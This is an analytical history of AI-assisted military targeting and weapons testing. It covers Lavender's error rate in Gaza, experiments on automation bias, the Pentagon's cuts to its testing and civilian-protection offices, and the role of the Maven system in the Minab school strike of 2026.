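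The witnesses have good reason to stay anonymous, since Netanyahu has called for an investigation of those who took part, but their anonymity makes it impossible for outsiders to judge what each one could have seen. The IDF could resolve much of this uncertainty without naming anyone by disclosing how often officers overrode recommendations from its AI tools. As of December 2026, it had not done so, i24NEWS reported. The IDF's account of careful analysts would be much more credible if officers rejected one recommendation in five than if they rejected one in a thousand, which, with an error rate near 10 percent, would mean they caught almost none of the errors.

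### Experiments on automation bias

Even officers with time to review a machine's recommendation might accept it without enough independent checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw advice from either a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in their own ability also affected how much they relied on the advice.

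Given this finding, a short course on AI may not solve the problem, because a little knowledge may make people trust AI more. But the participants were members of the public, and nobody would die if they misidentified an aircraft.

Holbrook and colleagues tried to make the stakes feel more real in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw images marked as showing enemies or civilians, then had to decide from memory whether to fire a drone's missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, most people changed their minds, and the share of correct decisions fell from about 70 percent to about 50. The task was meant to be uncertain, so it was reasonable to consider a second opinion, but participants gave too much weight to random advice.

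Professional training helps people catch wrong AI suggestions, but not reliably. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Even these experts, doing their own job with the scan in front of them, gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

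The timing of the AI's advice also matters. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues had people judge defendants in invented criminal cases. Wrong advice from a supposed AI harmed people's judgements more when they saw it before making their own judgement than after. Officers reviewing Lavender's recommendations were in the worse position, because they saw a name only after the software had marked it.

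Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to look for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. When the computer's advice came first, people did worse with less time, whether or not they had the computer's help. When they looked first and saw the advice afterwards, having less time hurt only the people working without it. This suggests having reviewers judge the evidence before they see the score. That would take longer than 20 seconds, because reviewers would need to be given evidence to examine.

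None of these experiments involved soldiers who had used the same software for weeks, lost friends in an attack and had superiors demanding more targets. Those conditions could easily make the bias stronger. B. said the officers stopped making fuller checks after they saw that Lavender was usually right, which is how one would expect automation bias to develop. But a soldier who knows that a mistake will kill a family may take more care than a student in a laboratory.

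A more basic limit is that the people in the experiments were free to disagree with the machine, and the researchers wanted them to be right. According to Abraham's sources, the army told officers they did not need to check Lavender's reasons. An officer following that policy would accept the recommendation even without automation bias, so better training against the bias would do little until the army changed the policy.

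### The software or the people who set its limits

Several experts interviewed for +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* pointed to human decisions as the cause. Zach Campbell, who researches surveillance at Human Rights Watch, called the technology problematic but said people had decided how to use it. The technology reporter Brian Merchant went further, saying AI gives armies a pretext for violence they already wanted.

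Much evidence supports this view. People decided that every junior militant was a target and that the army could bomb him at home. They also chose the threshold and the number of civilians who could die with him. Some of Lavender's errors also came from human decisions, such as training it on data about civil defence workers.

An example with invented numbers shows how much commanders' limits on expected deaths matter compared with the software's accuracy. Suppose the army bombs 1,000 homes, 10 percent of the targets are wrongly marked, and each strike kills the target and five other people, for 6,000 deaths. If engineers cut the error rate to 1 percent and the army cancelled the 90 mistaken strikes, 540 fewer people would die. If commanders instead left the software alone and refused any strike expected to kill more than one other person, 4,000 fewer people would die, even if all 1,000 strikes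 still went ahead within that limit.

Ben Daniel argues that the government wanted destruction on a scale that the army's old procedures could not produce, and that AI made it possible. The old procedure was slow enough to limit how many people the army could attack in their homes, whatever its leaders wanted. Once software removed that limit, the army applied its rules on civilian deaths to thousands of homes instead of a few dozen. The international lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak put more of the blame on the software's design in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026).

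Netanyahu's remark about bringing down buildings gives reason to doubt how much the software added. An army without approved targets can still bomb, and without Lavender it might have chosen houses with even less evidence. B. defended the software on similar grounds, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a serious argument, and nobody has published the error rate of human analysts working under the same pressure to compare with the 10 percent figure.

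That argument supports using software to find suspects, but it does not justify dropping the review. Software and a careful analyst would make different mistakes, and each could catch some of the other's. The army had the analysts to do the review, and by its own account its rules required it.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armies are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that the battlefield has become the testing ground. Lavender received a limited test in the sample check, which led to an estimate that one in ten people it marked was a mistake. In most fields that error rate would be a reason to keep checking each case, but the army reportedly took it as permission to stop doing so. The army also had little chance of learning about the mistakes later, since a wrong strike rarely produces a report of failure.

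## American testing rules since 2025

Ukraine learned to revise drones in weeks because Russian jamming left it little choice. In 2025 American officials began copying Ukraine's methods, although the United States was not fighting a similar war. They loosened testing rules for drones and many other systems.

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, gave four companies contracts to prototype long-range, single-use drones under a program called Artemis. Two of the companies were working with Ukrainian manufacturers. Artemis's manager, Trent Emeneker, called Ukraine's feedback loops "incredibly fast" in *Ukraine's Guerrilla Drone Warfare is Spurring a US Military Shift*, an article from UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet. In July, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth let colonels and Navy captains buy and test small drones themselves,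 much as Ukrainian units do. He also told the services to treat these drones as consumable supplies.

Cheap drones suit this approach, since crews fly them often and usually notice when they fail. But Hegseth wanted to buy all weapons faster. In November he renamed the Pentagon's buying process the Warfighting Acquisition System and said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Acquisition risk usually means the chance that a program wastes money or produces a disappointing weapon, and operational risk means the danger to forces in the field. The trade makes sense when a program fails early and cheaply, but a fault that nobody finds before troops receive the weapon adds to operational risk.

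Ukraine's method also depends on having an active enemy, which American companies lack. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that Ukraine's opponent is "constantly adapting". An American crew can fly a drone at home for a year without encountering a new Russian jammer. The nearest substitute is a test range where someone plays the enemy, so a country at peace arguably needs more testing than Ukraine does.

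Delay also does less harm in peacetime. In the invented example from the start of this history, a six-month delay for testing led to 60 deaths and prevented 16. A country at peace would suffer those 60 deaths only if war came during the six months. If a war is certain later in the weapon's life, testing first is better unless the chance of war during the test is above 16 ÷ 60, or about 27 percent. Hegseth could fairly reply that peace may not last, since the United States was at war with Iran within months of his speech.

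### The order to cut the test office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, to drop any work the law did not require and to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) also ended all the office's contractor support within seven days. Hegseth cited an internal review that found redundant functions, and said the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Around the same time he was cutting the staff who worked on protecting civilians in war.

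Cuts to contractors must account for most of the promised saving. The test office cost about $377 million a year, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*. Even if each civilian cost $250,000 a year, removing 96 of them would save only $24 million. Much of the rest went to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit whose specialists analyse tests and store the data. A June 2026 GAO review of the reorganisation found that the office's staff had trouble accessing test data for about two months when the institute's work stopped.

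The Pentagon has not shown how it arrived at $300 million. In an August 2026 letter released by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats on the armed services committees, were still asking for the studies behind the figure.

Unnamed sources quoted in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) gave another motive, saying senior officials were angry that the test office had put Golden Dome, a planned $175 billion missile defence system, on its oversight list. The law requires the office to oversee any program expected to cost more than $525 million to develop or $3 billion to buy, in 2020 dollars, so it had little choice but to include Golden Dome.

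### Why the staff figures differ

News reports and official documents give at least four figures for the office's size before the order.

| Source of the figure | Before the order | After the order | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence official, in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) | 94 | 46 planned | 82 civilians and 12 military staff before |
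| CBS News | 118 | 30 | Civilian employees |
| GAO's briefing slides | 126 | 30 | Authorised civilian posts |
| GAO's table by division | 89 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 | Authorised civilian posts |

Vacancies explain part of the difference. Of the 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. Vacancies do not explain why GAO's two counts of authorised posts differ by 37. Hegseth's order sent the military services' civilian employees back to those services, so some counts may include them and others may not, but no source confirms this.

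After the order, the office had 30 authorised civilian posts in June 2025 and 45 by the following January. GAO counted only civilians in that 45, whereas the total of 45 that Hegseth ordered was 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The office had therefore regained 15 posts, but it still had about half as many as before the order if the starting figure was 89, and about a third as many if it was 126.

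The new posts went mainly to cyber and space. The cyber division was back to nine of its former ten posts. The land warfare division, which covers equipment such as rifles and armoured vehicles, had fallen from 19 posts to 4 and recovered only to 5.

### Fewer weapons under oversight

The test office oversaw 173 programs in fiscal year 2025, down from 265 in 2024. The number had stayed between 237 and 266 since 2021. Some programs left the list because they had finished testing, merged with others or been cancelled, so the drop of 92 overstates the loss of oversight. The office removed others because it decided it no longer needed to watch them, and those decisions are harder to judge from outside.

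Although the list is shorter, each person has more to do. Calculated from GAO's figures, the number of programs per civilian post rose from about 3.0 to 3.8, and it would have reached almost six if the list had stayed at 265 programs. These ratios don't count the contractors who used to help.

The office's action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that they had been assigned programs in fields they did not know. Military Times reports that electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise. Losing that expertise is a problem for a military that is copying Ukraine, where jamming has brought down many drones.

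POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* reports that the number of programs whose operational testing the Pentagon's test office oversees fell from 251 to 152. The Army's new rifle, the XM7, was among those dropped. The office still oversees the rifle's live-fire testing, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*. The Army can still run its own trials with soldiers, but the office no longer checks whether those trials are hard enough.

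### The middle tier

Many newer programs never appear on the list. The "middle tier of acquisition" lets the services skip many of the usual steps to develop prototypes and field equipment faster. In February 2026 the test office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them.

The law does not explicitly require the office to oversee the middle tier. Action officers told GAO that the services could choose this faster route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO reported this as a worry about what could happen, and some of the 95 efforts the office does not oversee may be simple enough not to need its oversight. But a service that expects a bad test result now has a reason to prefer the middle tier, and an independent tester is most useful in those cases.

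Congress created the December 2025 exemption from operational testing, but in its defence act for fiscal year 2026 it also told the Secretary to request enough money for the test office to do its job. Lawmakers separately asked for a report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, and had not received it by May 2026.

### New AI models within 30 days

Hegseth applied the same thinking to AI on 9 January 2026, in a strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to get the latest commercial models to troops within 30 days of public release. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. It meets monthly, according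 to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

The board cannot waive the law on operational testing. But that law covers only major programs, and Congress had just exempted new software programs from the law's main requirement. Much military AI testing therefore depends on the department's own policies, which the board can waive.

Thirty days is enough for some tests. Evaluators who already have 3,000 questions with known answers can run them all through a new model in about a day. A perfect score would put the model's failure rate on similar questions below about 1 in 1,000. Realistic exercises in which officers use the model for planning take longer to organise.

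The number of models could be a bigger problem. In May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of approved suppliers of leading AI models on its most secret networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. If each supplier released three models a year, evaluators would have a new one to test about every two weeks. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has not expanded its testing staff or facilities to match.

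Hegseth described a cycle much like Ukraine's, with feedback from users "within days not years" and updates faster than an enemy can adapt. That could work well for software that summarises documents, because a reader can check a summary against the original. But one of the strategy's seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for managing battles, including the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The accounts from Gaza suggest that users may never learn about the worst mistakes in that kind of work.

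He also wanted officials to judge AI projects by how much people use them and how they affect missions, and to base future funding mainly on those measures. Heavy use is weak evidence that a system is accurate, because officers with automation bias will keep using it even if its answers are wrong, and officers who check each answer may use it less. The effect on missions is a better measure, but only if someone counts the mistakes.

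The strategy called for its leading projects to give their first demonstrations by July 2026, but Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed the deadline.

### The president's memorandum

President Trump gave similar instructions to all national security agencies on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told them to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and make the most advanced models available "without delay". The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration. It kept the earlier language about human accountability but dropped the requirement for several layers of review before deployment, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

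Agencies must still test AI systems for reliability and security. Trump gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for doing so, and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. He also asked for a plan that included an AI test range, if Congress pays for it.

One of his requirements is that agencies ensure no company can make major changes to an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This should help testers, who can't judge whether old results still apply if a supplier changes the model without telling them.

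Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum neither makes an office responsible for the reliability of AI systems nor provides money for the work. This is slightly too harsh, because Trump did say who should write the testing methods, though not who must apply them to a particular system or who can stop its deployment if it fails. An official facing a 30-day deadline has little reason to volunteer for either of those tasks.

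### Three people for responsible AI

The Pentagon already had a program, called Responsible AI, for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* examined how it was working. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. That month, the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the program, had filled three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

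Three people could not examine 378 uses in any depth, and they are not supposed to. The services and agencies do most of the work themselves, and the central office is meant to help them coordinate, which it also did badly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during that time that the council could have helped with. The council still has no charter. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations on the council and on staffing.

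GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four said their project had no requirements that matched the Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten selected projects can't give a reliable rate for all 378, but the answers show that some projects were going ahead without basic safeguards.

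The council stopped meeting more than a year before Hegseth issued the 2026 strategy, so the strategy is not solely to blame. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including a set of tools for generative AI.

A change in reporting lines in August 2025 may matter more in the long run. The Pentagon moved the Chief Digital and AI Office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who is also responsible for the Barrier Removal Board. That official now supervises both the people who oversee responsible AI and the board that removes obstacles to fielding AI. Congress created the test office to end a similar arrangement for weapons.

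### Was testing the cause of the delays?

Supporters of the changes are right that American weapons take too long to field. Russia has released new versions of the Geran's antenna every two or three months, and a program that takes 12 years cannot keep up. Not every complaint about the test office is self-serving, either. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, thought the office useful but "burdensome", and told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*) that scaling it back might make some sense. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

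The evidence that the test office caused much of the delay is poor, however. GAO's 2015 review found few disputes over operational testing that caused long delays. In a December 2025 report, GAO recommended saving time differently, by involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. According to Warren and Norcross, the Pentagon had carried out none of the report's 13 recommendations by August 2026. Following this advice would take more of the testers' time at the start of a program, and the test office now has fewer people.

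The Pentagon also argued that the office duplicated work the services already do. This was partly mistaken, because the services run the tests, while the office mainly checks that the plan is sound and that the data support the conclusions. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, acknowledged that it had taken on extra tasks, such as promoting new testing technology. Cutting those would be easier to defend than cutting its checks on the services' tests.

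William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon weapons buying under President Biden, worried most about losing the test office's second opinion. The Air Force's own test centre does most of the service's testing, he said, but may not have the clout to get a problem fixed. The test office could report the problem to Congress and the press. The Javelin and C-17 tests that the office forced on reluctant services support his view.

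Some critics of the cuts went too far. Zacharias said the office would "unquestionably fail", and Robert Behler, who led it during Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could manage the annual report, but the office did produce one for 2025. It judged fewer than half of the systems it could assess to be effective, which is a better argument against the cuts than either prediction because it means many faults remain to be found.

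The public may see less of the office's reports in future. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO, which has archived copies. Warren and Norcross demanded an explanation (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*), pointing out that the law requires an unclassified version of each report.

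### Has a weapon failed because of the cuts?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly traced a failure in the field to the cuts. The test office's action officers warned GAO of a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented" shortfalls, but GAO did not identify a case of this in its review, according to Military Times.

It is too early for that to be very reassuring. The order was only 18 months old, and many of the weapons that lost oversight in 2025 may not see heavy use for years. Faults can also go unfound and unrecorded because fewer people were looking for them.

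Even a clear failure would be hard to attribute. If the XM7 jammed in combat in 2028, investigators could check the Army's records to see whether its trials had missed the fault. They would also have to work out whether the test office would have insisted on a trial that found it. For that they would need evidence like that in the Javelin case, in which the office demanded a specific test and the missile failed it, but the office no longer reviews the XM7's operational test plans.

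## Target checking in the Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, seven weeks after Hegseth told officials to weigh the risks of AI "as if we were at war". American planners chose many of their targets with the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. On the first morning of the bombing, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A preliminary American inquiry found that U.S. forces were probably responsible.

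Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials, and they disagree about how much the software contributed.

### What Maven did and what people approved

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video for militants' hideouts. By 2026, the system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). An officer could click on a target, and Maven would propose a unit to attack it, a weapon and a direction of attack. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders had previously needed eight or nine systems to do this.

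Anthropic's language model Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. It scanned and summarised documents, according to the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Klare describes a larger role for the combined system, in which a commander could ask for a list of missile batteries or radar stations ranked by importance and get a new list within minutes of a strike. Claude had been in Maven for more than a year by the time of the war, so the Pentagon's new 30-day rule for adopting AI models does not explain its presence there.

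While officers were planning the war, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). People still had to approve each target. In the usual process, officers nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, normally a three-star general or admiral, approves it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, said on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

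Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time because it would not let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The administration called the company a supply-chain risk and began replacing Claude. The dispute was about permitted uses, so it is not evidence about how well Claude worked.

### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

Maven, which had Claude built into it, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, and the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. The rate was about 460 a day for the first 12 days and 290 a day for the next 26. The overall average of 340 a day was somewhat below Israel's rate in the first weeks of the Gaza war.

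The first day's targets should have been the easiest to check, because planners had weeks to do it. At an hour per site, the 50 hypothetical analysts from the Gaza example could have compared 1,000 sites with recent satellite images and public maps in two days, and all 13,000 in 26 days. An hour is too long for a missile launcher, though, because it may move before the check is finished.

The Washington Post's sources nevertheless said that older targets may not have been rechecked, given the speed and scale of the campaign. Planners had added hundreds of new locations in the final weeks. One person familiar with the process said the database staff may have had too much to get through.

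### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Human Rights Watch (2026) found from satellite images that an inner wall went up between February and September 2016, separating the school from the rest of the compound. The school also got its own entrance, without a security post. The Washington Post dates the first wall to 2015. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017, and the school had had an online presence for years.

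In 2019 an American intelligence analyst recorded that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst used a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years late, and in 2020 GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

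Analysts looked at the site several more times, but nobody updated the database. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) complained that the military had kept revalidating the school as a target. A U.S. official told the Associated Press that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school.

Old pictures are only part of the explanation. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reported that the imagery was seven years old, so it dated from about 2019. By then the wall was at least three years old and the play area was visible. A reviewer could have spotted the change even in the outdated images, but only by comparing them with still older ones or by looking up the site. Albergotti similarly argues that someone who saw one picture with a military label had little reason to doubt the label.

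Planners had later chances to catch the mistake. Reviewers normally look over targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, Albergotti's sources said. If something looks odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. It is not known whether anyone asked for this for Minab. Commanders can also order "target vetting", an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip this on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command vetted the target.

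Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) points out that a legal review based on the old classification would have missed the error, because the lawyer would have been judging an attack on a naval building. Having several people approve a target adds little safety if they all rely on the same database entry.

Accounts also differ on what the planners thought they were hitting. One Washington Post source said the planners had identified the building as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether the missile had hit the wrong building or the intelligence had been wrong.

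### The warnings commanders bypassed

On 7 July CNN cited three sources who said that the military's software platform for developing targets contained alerts that some of the intelligence on Iran was years old, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’* quotes the alerts' warning that the information "needed to be re-vetted". It is unclear whether this platform was part of Maven.

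Two of the sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" because they were rushing to provide targets at the start of the war. According to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, the sources said this contributed directly to the strike on the school. A U.S. official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Both accounts can be right, since the database had been wrong for about a decade and the alert was a late chance to discover the error.

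Re-vetting 1,000 targets at an hour each would have taken 1,000 hours. If that had saved the 150 or more people in the school, it would have taken less than seven hours of work per life saved. If the analysts had only an even chance of spotting the school, the figure would have been about 13 hours per expected life saved. This rough calculation uses hindsight, since planners could not have known that the list contained a school. But they could have started with the entries that the alerts had marked as most likely to be out of date.

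The argument that waiting also gets people killed is weak here. The United States chose when to start the war, and Democratic senators noted in a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026) that the administration had spent weeks planning it. Commanders had a reason to hit many sites at once, because people and equipment leave a base after the first bombs fall. But they could have attacked the rest of the base and held off on one building until somebody had checked it.

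### How many people died

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. *Schools Under Fire*, by da Mata and Samimi, reports the lowest count, 156, from Iranian authorities. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, spent months verifying names. According to AP, it identified 157 people, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and put the total at no more than 168. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives a United Nations mission's count, and WYSU (2026), a public radio station, carried an early NPR estimate.

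| Who gives the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, in da Mata and Samimi | 156 |
| UN mission, in EconoTimes | 157 |
| Airwars, in AP | 157 to 168 |
| NPR, on WYSU | At least 165 |
| Iranian state media, in AP | 168 |
| Iranian state media, in the Washington Post | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 182 (168 children and 14 adults) |

The figures from state media are inconsistent. AP reports 168 as the total, while CNN reports 168 children and 14 adults. The Airwars range fits the lower total better. Airwars also identified 34 adults, more than twice CNN's figure, so someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children.

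The number of missiles that hit the school and the time between them are also uncertain. Just Security describes three missiles, and says the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first and the second hit that room. A father waiting outside told the Washington Post that two more blasts followed the first within five or ten seconds. If he is right, nobody could have reassessed the target between missiles, so any useful check had to come before launch.

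### What officials have said

President Trump first suggested that Iran itself might have hit the school with a Tomahawk cruise missile, a weapon Iran does not have. In the summer he told reporters, "I don't think it was us," and later accepted in a Fox News interview that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. Hegseth said early on that the United States never targets civilians. Cooper eventually testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

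Within a week of the strike, the military had finished the first two stages of its usual damage assessment, which pointed to American responsibility. Cohen's sources said that as of early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts normally go through all the satellite images and other intelligence. They called the omission unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A U.S. official replied that a separate investigation had replaced the third stage.

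According to Lawfare, a general from outside the chain of command led that investigation and submitted the findings to Central Command in April. Central Command then held on to them. Cohen's sources said only a handful of officers could see what the people involved had told investigators, even though commanders still bombing Iran might have used that information to avoid repeating the mistake. After an American missile killed 10 civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained what had happened in less than a month.

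In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) attributes this to Hegseth's advisers, citing Bloomberg, and says the report had been nearly finished for months. It was still unpublished on 23 October and does not appear to have been released after the vote on 3 November.

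### Fewer people to protect civilians

The Pentagon had an office to prevent this kind of mistake, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress ordered in 2022. It trained military staff and helped update "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Under Hegseth, the Pentagon cut the office from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Central Command's own team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one.

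Wes Bryant, who ran the centre's assessments of civilian harm until he was forced out, told AP that the cuts stopped work on no-strike lists. This is the most direct link between the cuts and Minab, because a school on the list should have triggered an objection. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that, according to current and former officials, the wider civilian-protection program would almost certainly have reduced harm if it had survived.

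It is harder to show that a full staff would have saved this school. Bryant also said that while he worked at the Pentagon, people there knew the list was out of date, and the building had been a school for years before the centre opened. A staff of forty might not have checked the Minab site by February 2026. A defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre. NPR (2026) said it could not call the strike a direct result of the cuts, and the evidence does not support a much stronger conclusion.

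### How much did AI contribute?

In March most sources blamed people. According to Klare, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called "human error in wartime". Albergotti's sources said the base would have been on a target list that the military had built over decades. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post it would be surprising if the site had not been on a list before Maven was involved.

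By September, accounts of the Pentagon's internal investigation had added AI to the causes. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, lists outdated intelligence, satellite images that nobody had updated in time, and excessive trust in AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

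These accounts can be partly reconciled, because the school could have been on a preselected list for years and Maven could have drawn on that list to recommend it. Just Security raised this possibility in March, warning that software might give an old error "a false aura of analytical confidence". An officer who sees a site on a ranked list, with coordinates and a suggested weapon, may assume somebody has checked it recently. That would be automation bias, as with Lavender's lists in Gaza, even though the software itself had not misidentified anything.

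The September account deserves more weight than the March ones because it describes the findings of an investigation, while the earlier sources spoke within weeks of the strike. But it does not show that the strike would not have happened without AI. Petraeus's view is not evidence against the September account, since a person can make the final decision and still trust the software too much.

### Immature software or missing checks?

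Maven could have recommended the school even if it was working as designed. If 1 percent of the sites in a database have become civilian buildings, a program that copies the database's labels perfectly will put about ten such buildings on a list of 1,000 targets. Better image recognition or a more capable language model would not remove them unless the program also checked whether the labels were still correct.

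According to The Yeshiva World's summary of a Bloomberg report, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes after the strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian, but it still cannot correct the official database by itself. Central Command also brought in more public information and tightened its procedures for refreshing old targets.

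If those functions were new, Maven had been immature for one important task, proposing targets from records that were sometimes decades old. Testers could have discovered this before the war by giving Maven a few hundred buildings known to have changed from military to civilian use and counting how many it flagged.

Stanley and Cooper talked about speed but gave no error rate in the remarks that Klare quotes. The Air Force's 2021 experiment cannot supply the missing figure, because it involved a different system, which recognised objects in images.

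The evidence that people skipped existing checks is stronger, though it too comes from unnamed sources. The alerts about old intelligence apparently worked, but commanders went ahead anyway, which more software testing would not have prevented. Wartime haste explains only some of what went wrong. Analysts failed to update the database during years of peace, and Hegseth cut the civilian-protection staff in 2025, months before the war, so neither problem resulted from a rush to help troops.

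Military law already required planners to do everything feasible to verify that a target was not civilian, the check that would have mattered most. Just Security argues that relying on data years out of date was hard to reconcile with this duty, since the change was visible in public images. It considers a war-crimes prosecution unlikely without evidence of intent, and a military charge of dereliction of duty more realistic. The UN mission, however, cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

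### Is AI-assisted targeting safer than what came before?

Militaries made this kind of mistake long before Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had used an outdated map. The Decoder reports that some of the American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Defenders of AI can reasonably reply to critics of the Minab strike that the old way of keeping target lists was already failing.

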